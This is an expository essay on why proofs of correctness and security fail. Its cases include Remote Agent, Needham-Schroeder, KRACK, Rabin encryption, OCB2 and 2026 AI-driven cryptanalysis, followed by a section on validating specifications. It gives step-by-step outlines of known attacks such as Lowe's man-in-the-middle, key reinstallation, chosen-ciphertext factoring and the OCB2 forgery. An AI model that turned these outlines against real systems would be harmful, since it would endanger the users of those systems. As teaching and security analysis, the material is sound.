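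Remote Agent took control of the probe on 17 May 1999. The next morning, a command failed to execute. Two tasks were each waiting for an event that only the other could produce, because a different part of the Executive contained the same mistake. The mistake had not shown up in more than 300 hours of testing on the ground. The probe was healthy, and the controllers could switch Remote Agent off with a single command. They interrupted the experiment, found the error that afternoon, and completed the remaining objectives later in the week. They wrote a correction but never sent it to the probe, because they had not tested it enough and thought the error very unlikely to recur.

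None of the model checker's results turned out to be wrong. The faulty code was outside the model, and the developers had written it after the 1997 exercise ended. That exercise was a trial of the technique, and the group had not been assigned to check the whole program and lacked the resources to do so.

This was probably the easiest of the five failures to foresee, since the developers already had a description of the mistake and could have searched their new code for it. After the failure, Havelund and colleagues tested whether their tools could have caught it. They received the source code without being told where the error was. Over one weekend, one team read the code and picked out 700 suspicious lines, and the other modeled those lines and found the deadlock. Members of both teams had recognized the pattern from 1997, which makes the experiment a weaker test of the model checker but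 also shows how useful the earlier result could have been.

### The Needham-Schroeder protocol

In 1978 Roger Needham and Michael Schroeder published a protocol by which two people on a network can confirm each other's identity. Each has a *public key*, which anyone can use to encrypt messages that only its owner can read. If Alice and Bob already know each other's public keys, they exchange three messages:

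1. Alice sends Bob her name and a new random number, encrypted for Bob.
2. Bob sends back Alice's number with a random number of his own, encrypted for Alice.
3. Alice sends back Bob's number, encrypted for Bob.

Only Bob could have read Alice's number, so his reply seems to show her that she is talking to Bob. The third message seems to show him that he is talking to Alice.

*A Logic of Authentication* (Burrows, Abadi and Needham, 1989) introduced formal rules for working out what each party may believe after each message. For example, if you believe that only you and Joe know a key, you may believe that a message encrypted with it came from Joe. The paper included a proof about the Needham-Schroeder protocol. It also stated near the beginning that the logic dealt with the beliefs of trustworthy parties. The logic was not designed to handle a dishonest participant or to detect whether anyone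 had released a secret without permission.

Gavin Lowe, a computer scientist at Oxford, broke the protocol with an attacker who is both of these things. The attack described by Lowe (1995), in *An attack on the Needham-Schroeder public-key authentication protocol*, begins when Alice contacts Mallory, who is an ordinary user of the network:

1. Alice sends Mallory her name and her number, encrypted for Mallory.
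2. Mallory decrypts the message, encrypts it again for Bob, and sends it to him as if it came from Alice.
3. Bob replies with both numbers, encrypted for Alice. Mallory intercepts the reply and can't read it, but passes it on to her.
4. Alice was expecting a reply in exactly this form from Mallory. She decrypts it and sends Bob's number back, encrypted for Mallory.
5. Mallory encrypts Bob's number for Bob and sends it to him.

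Bob now believes he is talking to Alice. If Bob is a bank, Mallory can quote the two secret numbers as proof that he is Alice and ask Bob to transfer £1,000 out of her account. Mallory never has to break the encryption, because Alice does the one decryption he can't do himself.

The repair adds Bob's name to the second message. Alice expects a reply from Mallory, so she stops when she sees Bob's name. Lowe's *Breaking and Fixing the Needham-Schroeder Public-Key Protocol Using FDR* used a model checker to look for attacks on both versions. For the original protocol, the checker confirmed that Alice can rely on the identity of the person she contacts, but found the attack on Bob. For the repaired version, it found no attack on a small system in which one Alice and one Bob each take part in a single exchange. Lowe then proved by hand that any attack on a larger system would imply an attack on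 the small one.

This proof also relies on assumptions, including that an intruder can't alter an encrypted message without knowing the key. Lowe pointed out that a common way of encrypting long messages lets an intruder cut them into pieces that are still validly encrypted, and that the proof does not cover systems that use this method.

Lowe called the earlier proof incorrect, but it may be fairer to say that people took it to prove more than it did, since Burrows and colleagues had excluded dishonest participants and leaked secrets. They cited work from 1983 that did consider leaks, so other researchers knew which possibility was unexamined. The protocol was only three messages long, yet nobody found the attack until 17 years after the protocol was published.

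### Wi-Fi's four-way handshake

When a phone joins a Wi-Fi network protected by WPA2, the usual security standard at the time, the phone and the router exchange four messages. This *four-way handshake* confirms that both know the network's secret and produces a new key. The phone then *installs* the key, meaning that it starts encrypting data with it. The phone numbers each data packet with a counter that resets to 0 whenever it installs a key.

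Researchers had proved two results about this system:

- The handshake keeps the new key secret and confirms the identity of both parties.
- The encryption protects the data if the key is secret and no packet number is ever used twice with the same key.

To conclude that the data are safe, we also have to know that no packet number repeats. Neither proof showed this, but together they were reassuring. In the talk *KRACKing WPA2 by Forcing Nonce Reuse*, Vanhoef (2017) recalled a PhD defence the year before at which someone asked whether WPA2 was really secure. The answer was that it seemed so, because it had a proof and a long record without attacks.

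Vanhoef and Piessens, in *Key Reinstallation Attacks*, then showed how to make the numbers repeat. The attack, known as KRACK, uses a rule for coping with lost messages. The attacker first gets between the phone and the router by imitating the router on another radio channel. In the simplest version, the attack then goes like this:

1. The router sends the third message of the handshake. The phone answers with the fourth, installs the key, and starts sending packets numbered from the beginning.
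2. The attacker blocks the fourth message.
3. The router has received no answer, so it sends the third message again, as the standard requires.
4. The phone accepts it and installs the same key a second time. Its counter returns to 0, and the next packets reuse numbers that it has already used.

In WPA2's usual encryption method, the key and the packet number determine a stream of bits that the phone combines with the packet's contents. If two packets use the same stream, an attacker who knows or can guess the contents of one can work out the contents of the other.

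In his summary, also called *Key Reinstallation Attacks*, Vanhoef explains that the attack contradicts neither part of the handshake proof, because the attacker doesn't learn the key from the handshake and can't impersonate anyone in it. The proof did not model when a device installs the key, so it did not rule out a device installing the same key twice.

*A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2* (Cremers, Kiesl and Medinger, 2020) identified three simplifications in the 2005 handshake proof, any one of which was enough to hide the attack. The proof's model ran each handshake straight through, so a phone could never go back and accept the third message again. It did not represent the properties of the encryption, so a repeated number would have done no harm. It also left out every counter except the one for the key that protects broadcasts to the whole network. The proof relied on this counter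 always increasing, which is false for some devices that follow the standard.

Vanhoef reported that every Wi-Fi device was vulnerable to some variant of the attack. Android and some Linux devices fared worst because they installed an all-zero key the second time. The cause seems to have been a remark in the standard suggesting that devices erase part of the key from memory after installing it. Windows and iPhones ignored a repeated third message, which violated the standard but protected them from the main attack. A related attack on the broadcast key still worked. If their developers had tried to verify them against the standard, the proof would have failed, and the obvious correction would have made them vulnerable to the main attack.

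Repairing the protocol took several attempts. Vanhoef and Piessens proposed countermeasures, and the standards body adopted a slightly different one. In 2018 the two researchers found ways around both. They suggested further changes and recommended a formal model of the standard.

Cremers and colleagues built a formal model of WPA2 that includes the handshake, the separate exchange that distributes broadcast keys, and a power-saving mode that some of the later attacks had used. In their model, the attacker learns a key as soon as any counter value is used twice with it, which is worse than what usually happens in practice. Without repairs to the protocol, the model reproduced the KRACK attacks, which is good evidence that it was detailed enough to detect them. They then proved, using about 70 intermediate results, that two repairs are enough to keep the keys secret and to let the phone and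 router authenticate each other. The phone must not reset the counter of a key that is already in use, and it must delete the broadcast key before going to sleep.

The new proof also relies on assumptions, such as that a single connection never runs the four-way handshake and the broadcast-key exchange at the same time, which Cremers and colleagues believe is what the standard intends. They did not settle whether an attacker can still make a phone reinstall a broadcast key and accept old broadcasts again. A proof about the design also does not cover mistakes in particular devices, such as Kr00k, a flaw that made some Wi-Fi chips continue to transmit data after a device had disconnected.

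Vanhoef describes the idea behind KRACK as "rather trivial in hindsight". Anyone who had compared the two original results could have noticed that the condition about packet numbers was still unproved. Checking that condition was harder, because the original version of WPA2 explained how a device should process the handshake messages but not always when. The full Wi-Fi standard has since grown to more than 3,000 pages.

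### Which assumptions failed

| Case | What people had established | What turned out to be false or missing |
|---|---|---|
| Ariane 5 | Three variables would not overflow | Horizontal velocity would stay within Ariane 4's range, and a backup would survive whatever stopped the main unit |
| Warsaw A320 | The reversers stayed locked until both shock absorbers were compressed | An aircraft that has landed soon compresses both |
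| Remote Agent | One part of the Executive contained five errors | Nobody had checked the code that failed |
| Needham-Schroeder | Honest participants could trust each other's identity | Every participant is honest and keeps secrets |
| WPA2 | The key is secret, and the encryption works if packet numbers never repeat | Packet numbers never repeat |

Checking more of the code against the same properties would have helped only with Remote Agent. In the other cases, the assumption was about a trajectory, a runway, a participant's honesty or the way two protocols fitted together, and a more careful proof of the original statements would not have tested it.

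The assumptions also differed in how easily an outsider could have found them. For both security protocols, the crucial assumption was in print. Burrows and colleagues explicitly excluded dishonest participants, and the result about encryption included the condition that numbers must not repeat. On Ariane 5, by contrast, the Inquiry Board found no direct justification in the source code for leaving the three variables unprotected, and the amount of documentation hid the decision from outside reviewers. Having the assumptions in print is an advantage of formal work, although six years passed before Lowe published an attack by a dishonest participant, and KRACK came more than a decade after the handshake proof.

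Ariane 5 is the only one of the five cases in which reusing the system made a true assumption false. The Board recommended that engineers make every restriction on a piece of equipment explicit. A note giving the largest horizontal velocity the unit could handle would have prompted engineers to compare that limit with the new trajectory.

### What selected failures cannot show

These cases are famous because something went wrong, so they don't show how often proofs fail. Ariane 4 flew with the same software and never had this failure, and inquiry boards don't investigate A320 landings in which the plane stops on the runway. Only two of the five cases involved a published proof of the property that people cared about. The surveys of verified software are better evidence about failure rates because the researchers chose the systems before looking for errors, but the surveys covered only a few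 systems.

Hindsight also makes the failures look easier to prevent than they were. In each case, a particular test or question would have exposed the problem. Investigators can easily identify it because they already know what went wrong, but the people involved had many others to consider. The Inquiry Board noted that reviews of a programme the size of Ariane 5 deal successfully with "literally thousands of problems and potential failures".

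These cases also don't show whether proof works better than testing, because there are examples to support either method. Remote Agent's error went undetected through 300 hours of tests, while a model checker had found a very similar error with at most 20 seconds of computation per run, after 12 person-weeks of work on the model. One realistic test would have revealed Ariane 5's error, which the engineers' reasoning had missed.

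## What does "provably secure" mean in cryptography?

Lowe's proof about the repaired Needham-Schroeder protocol assumed that an intruder can't read or alter an encrypted message without the key. Cryptographers try to justify such assumptions with proofs about the encryption itself. They call a scheme *provably secure* if they have stated exactly what an attacker must be unable to do and proved that the scheme meets this requirement. The proof covers only the mathematical design, not whether a program such as libcrux implements it correctly.

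The *one-time pad* is secure without any assumptions about what is hard to compute. The sender combines the message with a random key that is as long as the message and never uses that key again. For every possible message of that length, some key would have produced the same encrypted text, so an attacker learns nothing about the message except its length, even with unlimited computing power. But the sender and receiver must already share a secret key as long as all the data they will ever send, which is rarely practical.

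Most encryption uses short keys. An attacker could in principle try them all, so the scheme is secure only if that would take too long. Nobody knows how to prove that no faster attack exists. For public-key encryption, such a proof would also settle the P versus NP question, by showing that some problems with easily checked solutions are hard to solve. So cryptographers instead use a reduction, like the ones behind the undecidability theorems. They prove that anyone who could break the scheme could also solve a problem that people believe is hard.

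### Rabin's proof and the attack inside it

In 1979 Michael Rabin published an encryption scheme based on factoring, the problem of splitting a number into primes. The owner of the key chooses two large primes, keeps them secret and publishes their product *n*. To encrypt a number, the sender squares it and keeps the remainder after division by *n*. To decrypt, the owner takes a square root, which is easy for someone who knows the primes.

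Suppose the primes are 7 and 11, so that *n* is 77. (Real keys have hundreds of digits.) The square of 10 is 100, which leaves a remainder of 23 when divided by 77, so the message 10 becomes 23. But 32, 45 and 67 also become 23, so the owner finds four possible messages and needs some way to tell which one the sender meant.

Now suppose someone builds a machine that finds a square root of any such number without knowing the primes. They could use it to factor *n*:

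1. Choose a number at random, say 10, and square it to get 23.
2. Give 23 to the machine, which returns 10, 32, 45 or 67. It has no way of telling which of the four was the starting number.
3. If it returns 45, subtract 10 to get 35. The greatest common divisor of 35 and 77 is 7, which is one of the primes. (If it returns 32, the same calculation gives 11.)
4. If it returns 10 or 67, start again with another number.

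Step 3 works because 45² and 10² leave the same remainder when divided by 77, so 77 divides their difference, 45² − 10² = (45 − 10) × (45 + 10) = 35 × 55. Since 77 divides neither 35 nor 55, each is divisible by one of 77's two prime factors. Greatest common divisors are quick to compute even for enormous numbers. Each attempt succeeds half the time, so the chance of failing 20 times in a row is less than one in a million.

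Recovering messages is therefore about as hard as factoring. But this covers only one kind of break, in which the attacker recovers a whole random message from its encrypted form. An attacker who suspects that the message is 10 can still check that guess by squaring 10 and seeing whether the result is 23.

Ron Rivest, one of the inventors of the RSA encryption system, soon noticed a more serious problem, that the whole system is in danger if an attacker can trick the owner into decrypting a number of the attacker's choice. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute article *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don’t Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness* describes this as one of several ways in which provably secure systems have been broken. For example, the attacker squares 10 modulo 77, sends the result, 23, to the owner, and manages to see the answer. If the answer is 45, the attacker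 subtracts 10 to get 35, then computes the greatest common divisor of 35 and 77, which is the secret prime 7.

These are the steps of the proof, with the owner in place of the imaginary machine. The proof shows how to factor *n* using anything that finds square roots, and the owner finds square roots. The theorem is still true, but it assumes the attacker never gets help from the owner.

To block this attack, senders could put a recognizable pattern in every message, and the owner could refuse to return any square root without it. An attacker who starts from a patterned number then almost always gets that same number back and learns nothing. But this also breaks the proof, because a machine that finds only patterned roots could read people's messages but would not help anyone factor *n*. Cryptographers later designed schemes with proofs of security against attackers who may request the decryption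 of anything except the message they are trying to read. Ronald Cramer and Victor Shoup published an efficient one in 1998.

### What attackers can see

That year Daniel Bleichenbacher showed that attackers needed much less than a full decryption to recover a message. Web servers used an RSA encryption format in which every correctly formed message began with the same two bytes. If a decrypted message began with anything else, many servers sent back an error. An attacker who had intercepted an encrypted message could alter it so that the number it encrypted was multiplied by a known amount, then send it to the server. If there was no error, the multiplied number had to lie within a narrow range. After about a million queries, these ranges left only one possible message.

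Bleichenbacher's attack changed many people's view of what a security proof should cover, although this format had no proof to refute. An attacker who can request decryptions had seemed rather artificial, but the attack showed that a common server would respond to a million queries from strangers.

Even a proof that allows for such requests usually treats the decrypting computer as a box that receives one number and returns another, but a real computer also uses electricity. To decrypt an RSA message, it raises the encrypted number to a secret exponent. It commonly does this by squaring the current number for each binary digit of the exponent, with an extra multiplication if the digit is 1. Squaring and multiplying can draw visibly different amounts of power, so someone measuring the supply can sometimes read off the secret digits in order. Paul Kocher, Joshua Jaffe and Benjamin Jun described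 this attack in *Differential Power Analysis* (1999), along with a statistical method that works when the differences are too small to see. As with seL4 and timing, the theorem doesn't cover the attack because its model leaves out the physical quantity that reveals the secret.

### Wrong proofs

Sometimes the theorem itself is false. Alexandra Boldyreva and colleagues published a paper in 2007 on *ordered multisignatures* (OMS), which let several people sign in sequence and produce one short signature. MIRI recounts that Hwang and colleagues easily broke the "provably secure" scheme two years later, and that the fault lay in a four-page proof of one theorem. (MIRI calls the broken scheme OMS, but the title of the attack paper refers to the other scheme in the 2007 paper, for *identity-based sequential aggregate signatures*.)

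The error in OCB2 lasted longer. OCB2 is a method for encrypting long messages with a *block cipher*, such as AES, which scrambles 16 bytes at a time. OCB2 also adds a tag that lets the recipient detect forgeries. Phillip Rogaway published it in 2004 with a proof that anyone who could forge a message could also tell the block cipher apart from a random scrambling. OCB2 became an international ISO standard in 2009. In 2018, *Cryptanalysis of OCB2*, by Akiko Inoue and Kazuhiko Minematsu, showed how to forge a message after seeing the encryption of one suitably chosen message.

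OCB2 combines each block with a secret *mask* that depends on the block's position. It applies the mask both before and after the cipher for every block except the last, where it applies the mask only before. Rogaway's proof relied on a result that mixing these two treatments is safe as long as an attacker never sees both with the same mask. Rogaway overlooked that an attacker can get both with the same mask. The first block of a two-block message is masked before and after the cipher, but in a one-block message the first block is also the last, so the same mask is applied only before. The attacker therefore asks for the encryption of a two-block message and uses the result to build a one-block forgery. The correct tag for the forgery is the second block of the original message combined with the second block of its encryption, both of which the attacker already has.

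Within weeks, other cryptographers extended the attack so it could also read messages. The attack didn't rely on a weakness in AES, and it doesn't work on OCB1 or OCB3. ISO later dropped OCB2 from the standard.

A proof checker would probably have caught the gap about masks, but it would not have helped with Rabin's scheme, whose theorem was correct but assumed too weak an attacker. The cryptography blog post *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) warns that machine-checked proofs in this field depend heavily on how people formulate the theorem, and that checking the formulation often takes human experts.

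### When the hard problem gets easier

Even a correct proof with a realistic model of the attacker assumes that the underlying problem is hard to solve. People believe this largely because attempts to solve the problem have failed. In NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026), the MIT computer scientist Vinod Vaikuntanathan says that people with the best AI models should be encouraged to attack cryptography, because nothing else would make us trust it more. Several such attempts succeeded in 2026.

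One of them was against HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. HAWK uses *lattices*, regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions, and finding the secret key means finding a hidden transformation between two lattices. According to The Hacker News' *Claude AI Just Cracked a Post-Quantum Test Scheme* (2026), Daniël van Gent and Ludo Pulles had already proved that a suitable symmetry would reduce this to an easier problem in a lattice of about half the dimension. They said their result did not affect HAWK at the time. Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview then found a suitable symmetry for HAWK in about 60 hours of work, costing roughly $100,000.

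The expected work to recover a HAWK-256 key fell from 2^64 to 2^38. HAWK-256 is a small version published as a target for attackers, and an attack on it now takes under four hours on one large server. For HAWK-512, one of the versions meant for real use, the estimate fell from 2^150 basic operations to 2^108, which is still far too many to carry out. ITWeb's *The lock that will always be broken* (2026) reports that HAWK's developers withdrew it from the US standards process the next day, because a repair would have made it too large or slow to compete.

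Anthropic's next result concerned a broader family of lattice problems, including some that underlie ML-KEM, the key-agreement method that libcrux implements. On 30 November the company published a quantum algorithm that solves some problems in this family in *quasi-polynomial* time, which grows much more slowly than exponential time as the problem gets larger. But the Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers who examined the result, estimated that 2^1000 quantum operations would not come close to breaking the smallest version of ML-KEM. IT-Administrator's *Anthropic rüttelt an Post-Quanten-Kryptografie* (2026) explains that the algorithm gains its advantage as the blocks that make up the lattice get larger, while ML-KEM keeps the block size fixed at 256 and increases security by using more blocks.

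So an assumption about how difficulty grows can fail without making any system in use easier to break. An algorithm that is faster "in the long run" may beat the old ones only at key sizes that nobody will ever need. Still, in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, Zvi quotes Anthropic as saying that the result lowers its long-term confidence in structured lattices, the kind that ML-KEM uses. Three companion papers raised Anthropic's confidence in unstructured ones.

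*How to Respond Not if but When* (Knodel, 2026) urged people alarmed by the news to distinguish a weakened assumption from a broken scheme. The distinction also has a logical basis. A security reduction shows that breaking the scheme would solve the underlying problem, but it doesn't show the converse, that solving the problem would break the scheme. The converse is also true of Rabin's scheme, because anyone who factors *n* can decrypt like the owner. For other schemes, it needs its own proof.

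The findings announced on 5 December 2026 appear to be more serious, but outsiders know much less about them. In a joint statement, OpenAI and Anthropic said that each company had discovered mathematical flaws in part of the internet's cryptography during tests of models it had not yet released. They added that these flaws "have always existed". The companies said the weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public, do not affect the US post-quantum standards, and have nothing to do with the lattice papers. They did not name the affected algorithms and are withholding their methods.

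The companies are moving their own systems to the newer standards by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned. Earlier that week, the US National Security Agency had called the discoveries a "significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic speed up efforts to prevent cryptography attacks*. Someone responsible for a system with a security proof can't tell from the statement whether the problem the proof depends on is affected.

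### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) in October 2026 showed what happens to a large body of conditional proofs when their condition is false. The hypothesis concerned *3-SAT*, the problem of deciding whether *n* true-or-false variables can be set to satisfy every rule in a list, where each rule mentions at most three of the variables.

Trying every setting of a 3-SAT formula's *n* variables takes about 2^*n* steps. Researchers have reduced this to about 1.31^*n*, but the exponential time hypothesis (ETH) implies a limit to such improvements. ETH, which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999, is the conjecture that for some number *c* greater than 1, no algorithm can solve 3-SAT in fewer than about *c*^*n* steps in the worst case.

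OpenAI and Anthropic both announced on 26 October 2026 that their models had disproved the exponential time hypothesis (ETH). UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results* describes OpenAI's algorithm, which takes *subexponential* time, meaning that for every fixed *c* above 1, it takes fewer than *c*ⁿ steps once *n* is large enough. It also counts the solutions, and it works for rules of any fixed length, not just three. Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* notes that the machine-checked version proves a slightly weaker speed bound than the paper, but still refutes ETH.

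Researchers had used ETH much as cryptographers use factoring. One example involves *3-colouring*, the problem of colouring the points of a network with three colours so that no two linked points match. 3-SAT can be translated into 3-colouring without making the problem much larger, so a subexponential algorithm for colouring would give one for 3-SAT. If ETH were true, neither algorithm could exist. The translation is still correct, but it no longer rules out a subexponential algorithm for colouring.

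In this example the conclusion is also false. Two true-or-false variables can record a point's colour, so a rule about two linked points needs only four, and OpenAI's algorithm can handle rules of that length. For other problems, the refutation removes the reason to think they are hard but doesn't provide a faster way to solve them.

GeekWeek's *Sztuczna inteligencja obaliła słynną hipotezę. Matematycy łapią się za głowy* reports Anthropic's estimate that more than 800 papers assumed ETH. Daniel Lokshtanov, a computer scientist in Santa Barbara, thought about 50 of his own might become irrelevant or need re-examination, according to NDTV's *AI May Have Disproved A 27-Year-Old Computer Science Theory*. Ryan Williams of MIT, who had publicly doubted the hypothesis for years, said he felt vindicated in an interview published as The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026).

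OpenAI's refutation did not directly break any encryption in use. Most cryptographic proofs assume that more specific problems, such as factoring, are hard for the randomly chosen keys people use, not just in the worst case. However, IT-Administrator mentions new attacks on structured lattices that build on the refutation. These attacks run on ordinary computers and take slightly less than exponential time.

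### Is "proof" the right word?

Neal Koblitz, one of the inventors of elliptic-curve cryptography, and Alfred Menezes have criticized the term "provable security" since 2004 in their *Another Look* series of papers. They think the word "proof" misleads people by suggesting complete certainty and something so technical that only a few specialists should expect to read it. They prefer "argument" because they think it encourages people to examine the reasoning and disagree with it. They also object that the theorem-and-proof style borrowed from mathematics often makes papers in the field confusing.

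One of their main complaints is that a proof may guarantee too little security at the key sizes people use. Rabin's reduction needs about two attempts if the machine always works, but about 2,000 if it works on only one input in a thousand. Many reductions add far more work than this. Suppose a proof turns any attack into a method of factoring that takes 2^40 times as long, and suppose factoring a number of the chosen size takes 2^110 steps. Then the theorem guarantees only that an attack takes at least 2^70 steps, which a well-funded attacker could manage. The designers may still call the scheme "as hard to break as factoring". Larger keys would make up the difference but slow the scheme down, so people often choose the key size as if the reduction added no work.

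The cryptographer Ivan Damgård defended the practice in *A "Proof-Reading" of Some Issues in Cryptography* (2007). MIRI cites that paper to support the claim that security reductions can be useful even though the term "provably secure" misleads non-experts, and adds that formal proofs offer more precision than any other method. To write a reduction, designers have to state what counts as a break, what the attacker may do and which problem has to be hard. Rivest could attack Rabin's scheme neatly because the proof had made all three clear. Reductions also let cryptographers study a few problems, such as factoring, instead of starting over with each new scheme.

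Koblitz and Menezes are right about the word, and their point about numbers matters to anyone choosing a key size. But most of the failures described here are reasons to state theorems more carefully and check them better, which would be hard to do without proofs. A shortage of independent problems is harder to fix. When many schemes depend on the same problem, progress in solving it threatens them all, however good their proofs are. The review group therefore recommends *hybrids*, which combine schemes based on different mathematics so that an attacker has to break both, and systems in which engineers can quickly replace one scheme with another.

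## How can anyone check that a specification says what was meant?

A proof can show that something such as a program or the design of a scheme meets its formal specification, but not that the specification says what its author meant, because nobody has put that meaning into a form a proof can use. No proof checker could therefore have shown that Rabin's theorem assumed too weak an attacker. If the author does write down the intended meaning exactly, the result is a second formal specification, and someone still has to check that it says what the author meant.

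### The moon at Thule

On 5 October 1960, the American early-warning station at Thule, in Greenland, reported a large number of Soviet missiles on their way to the United States. The people who met to assess the threat didn't believe it, because the system was new, international tension was fairly low, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York. The moon had risen, and the station's radar was picking up signals reflected from it, which the designers had not allowed for.

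In *The Limits of Correctness*, Smith (1985) argues that a proof that the warning program was correct would not have prevented the false alarm. Designers base both a program and its specification on a *model*, a simplified description of the part of the world they care about. The model at Thule left out the moon, so a specification based on it would have left out the moon too. A proof would have shown only that the program and the specification agreed. Smith wants computer scientists to call this "relative consistency" rather than correctness.

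A specification can also fail to say what its author meant even when nothing unexpected happens. Smith imagines a program meant to factor a number C. Its specification requires it to produce A and B such that A × B = C. The specification's author gives the program 14, expecting 2 and 7, and gets 1 and 14. The author then adds that neither factor may be 1, but the next version could answer −1 and −14.

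Everyday objects are even harder to specify. Suppose you order a refrigerator from a supplier and specify that it must stay between 3 and 6 degrees, use at most 200 watts and cost less than $100 to make. A cold plastic bag might meet the specification, and so might a refrigerator that fires projectiles when someone opens the door. The specification is also too strict, because a customer could run a toaster inside the refrigerator and complain that the temperature is wrong. Contracts between people work because both sides share a great deal of common sense that neither writes down.

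Smith concludes that people should trust a program only after experience with it in real use. Simulations don't count, since they rely on the same model as the program. He accepts that attempting a proof often uncovers mistakes, because it forces people to make the model explicit. This benefit may matter more than he allows. An astronomer could have objected to a written assumption that only missiles return echoes of this kind, even though no proof would have mentioned the moon.

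### Fetzer's argument

Three years later, the philosopher James Fetzer attacked program verification on other grounds. His *Program verification* (1988) argues that an algorithm is a logical structure, so people can prove things about it by deduction. A program in a computer's memory is part of a physical system, whose behavior people can learn only from experience. He concludes that no proof can guarantee how a program will perform, even in theory.

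Ten verification researchers replied in a letter, *Editorial Process Verification* (Ardis, Basili and colleagues, 1989). They called Fetzer's article "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous" and said he had cited nobody who claimed an absolute guarantee. Fetzer answered that the computer scientist C. A. R. Hoare had claimed one. Hoare had written that people could in principle deduce all the consequences of running a program from its text.

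The logician Jon Barwise quoted that passage when he reviewed the dispute. A reader then pointed out that Hoare had written about running a program "in any given environment", and that the quotation omitted that phrase. Barwise replied that the phrase didn't settle the matter, because Hoare is right if "environment" means a mathematical model of the computer, and Fetzer is right if it means the physical computer. Barwise regards verification as applied mathematics in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*, and applied mathematics tells people about the world to the extent that the model fits.

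The ten researchers were not entirely fair to Fetzer. In *The Very Idea of Program Verification*, a draft reply, McCarthy (1989), one of the field's founders, says the field's goal is to eliminate the testing of programs on cases. But he also lists what could still go wrong with a verified program, including a faulty machine, a faulty compiler and a specification that doesn't describe what the customer wanted. Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, thinks Fetzer's argument works only against someone who would give up testing altogether. Fetzer (1990) himself stated the main point much more mildly, saying that nobody can know how a system will perform without testing it.

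Fetzer's gap is between the program and the machine, while Smith's is between the specification and what people want. A radar computer that never failed would still have reported the moon as an attack. McCarthy made much the same distinction that Jackson and Zave made six years later with their turnstile. His example is a program that helps control landings at an airport. Proving that the aircraft land safely would require a mathematical theory of the sensors, the radio and whether the pilots obey.

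Nancy Leveson, one of the ten, made a similar argument in a later column, which egdaylight quotes. She wrote that formal verification can show only that two formal models are consistent, and that almost all accidents involving software come from unsafe requirements.

### Too weak, vacuous or silent

Here is a two-line specification for a program that sorts a list of numbers:

```
the result is in increasing order (repeats allowed)
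every entry of the result is in the input
```

An empty list satisfies both lines, whatever the input. It has no entries, so no two are out of order and none is missing from the input. A program that always returns an empty list is therefore correct by this specification, and the proof is very short.

The usual repair is to require each value to occur exactly as often in the result as in the input. Requiring only that every input value appear in the result would still allow a program to turn 3, 1, 3 into 1, 3.

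Suppose the author had made the opposite mistake and required every entry to be *larger* than the one before. No arrangement of 3, 1, 3 satisfies that, so no program could meet the full specification, and anyone who attempted the proof would find out. People would have discovered the wrong specifications in libcrux the same way if anyone had finished the proofs. But a specification that requires too little makes the proof easier, so people will probably notice the mistake only if they look for it.

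A specification is *vacuous* if a program meets it only because the specification never applies. If the sorting program's precondition were that the list has fewer than five entries and more than ten, every program would pass, because no list meets the precondition.

A specification can also leave open a case that matters to someone. If a program sorts emails by date, even the repaired specification allows two emails from the same day to come out in either order. A user who had already sorted the emails by sender might expect each day's messages to stay in that order, but some programs that meet the specification would scramble them. Nobody can tell from the specification whether its author left this open on purpose, to give programmers more freedom, or never thought of it.

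### Testing a specification

People can compare a specification with what they meant only at particular points. One way is to write down a property that should follow from the specification and try to prove it. For example, a sorted list should be as long as the original. This can't be proved from the two-line specification, because an empty list satisfies that specification even when the original list isn't empty.

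Amazon used this method for Cedar, a language in which developers write rules about who may do what in an application. One rule might permit the owner of a to-do list to do anything with it, and another might forbid interns to create lists. Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues (2024), in *How We Built Cedar*, wrote a specification in Lean of about 1,700 lines, which describes what some 11,600 lines of production code should do. Since 1,700 lines are still too many to take in at once, they proved several short statements about them:

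- If any "forbid" rule applies to a request, Cedar denies it.
- If no "permit" rule applies, Cedar denies it.
- The order of the rules makes no difference.

Someone who doesn't know Lean can read these and decide whether they are what Amazon's customers want. Writing the proofs also exposed four bugs in the part of Cedar that checks rules for mistakes in advance, including one that could have made it run forever. But this method only covers consequences that somebody thinks of.

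*Vacuity detection* finds parts of a specification that never apply. For each condition the program has to meet, a tool checks whether any permitted run reaches the point where the condition matters. A simple way is to replace the condition with a false one, such as 1 = 2, and run the proof again. If the proof still succeeds, no permitted run reaches that point, and the original proof succeeded only because the condition never applied. This would catch the impossible precondition but not the two-line sorting specification, which applies to every run and is too weak.

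People can use *mutation* to check whether a specification is too weak. They damage the program on purpose, for instance by making it drop the last entry of a list, and then run the proof again. If the proof still succeeds, the specification permits the damage. Fonseca and colleagues did much the same to IronFleet. They disabled its filter for duplicate requests, and it still passed verification.

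A damaged program can pass even when the specification is correct. The change may have no effect, or may affect only something the author meant to leave open, like the order of emails from the same day, so a person has to look at each case. A failed proof is also less informative than a successful one, because a proof may exist that the prover didn't find.

Another method is to specify the same thing twice, in different ways, and compare the results. McCarthy recommended redundant specifications for this purpose. Amazon runs both the Lean version of Cedar and the production code on millions of random rules and requests. If the answers differ, at least one version is wrong. These comparisons exposed ten bugs, and random tests of other expected properties exposed eleven more. But a comparison can't reveal a mistake that both versions share, and two separate teams briefed by the designers at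 Thule would probably both have left out the moon.

Developers still need to try the system out. Gerwin Klein, a developer of the seL4 kernel, told Paulson that the team tests even its verified code, partly to confirm that the kernel offers programmers what the team intended.

### What turned up in Amazon's proofs

Priya, Zhou and colleagues spent a year rechecking another Amazon project (*Verifying Verified Code*, 2021). The project, aws-c-common, is a library that provides basic data structures to many of the company's C programs. Amazon's engineers had written 169 *unit proofs* about it. A unit proof looks like an ordinary test, except that its inputs are arbitrary. A tool called CBMC searches for any input, up to a size limit, that meets the preconditions and violates a check.

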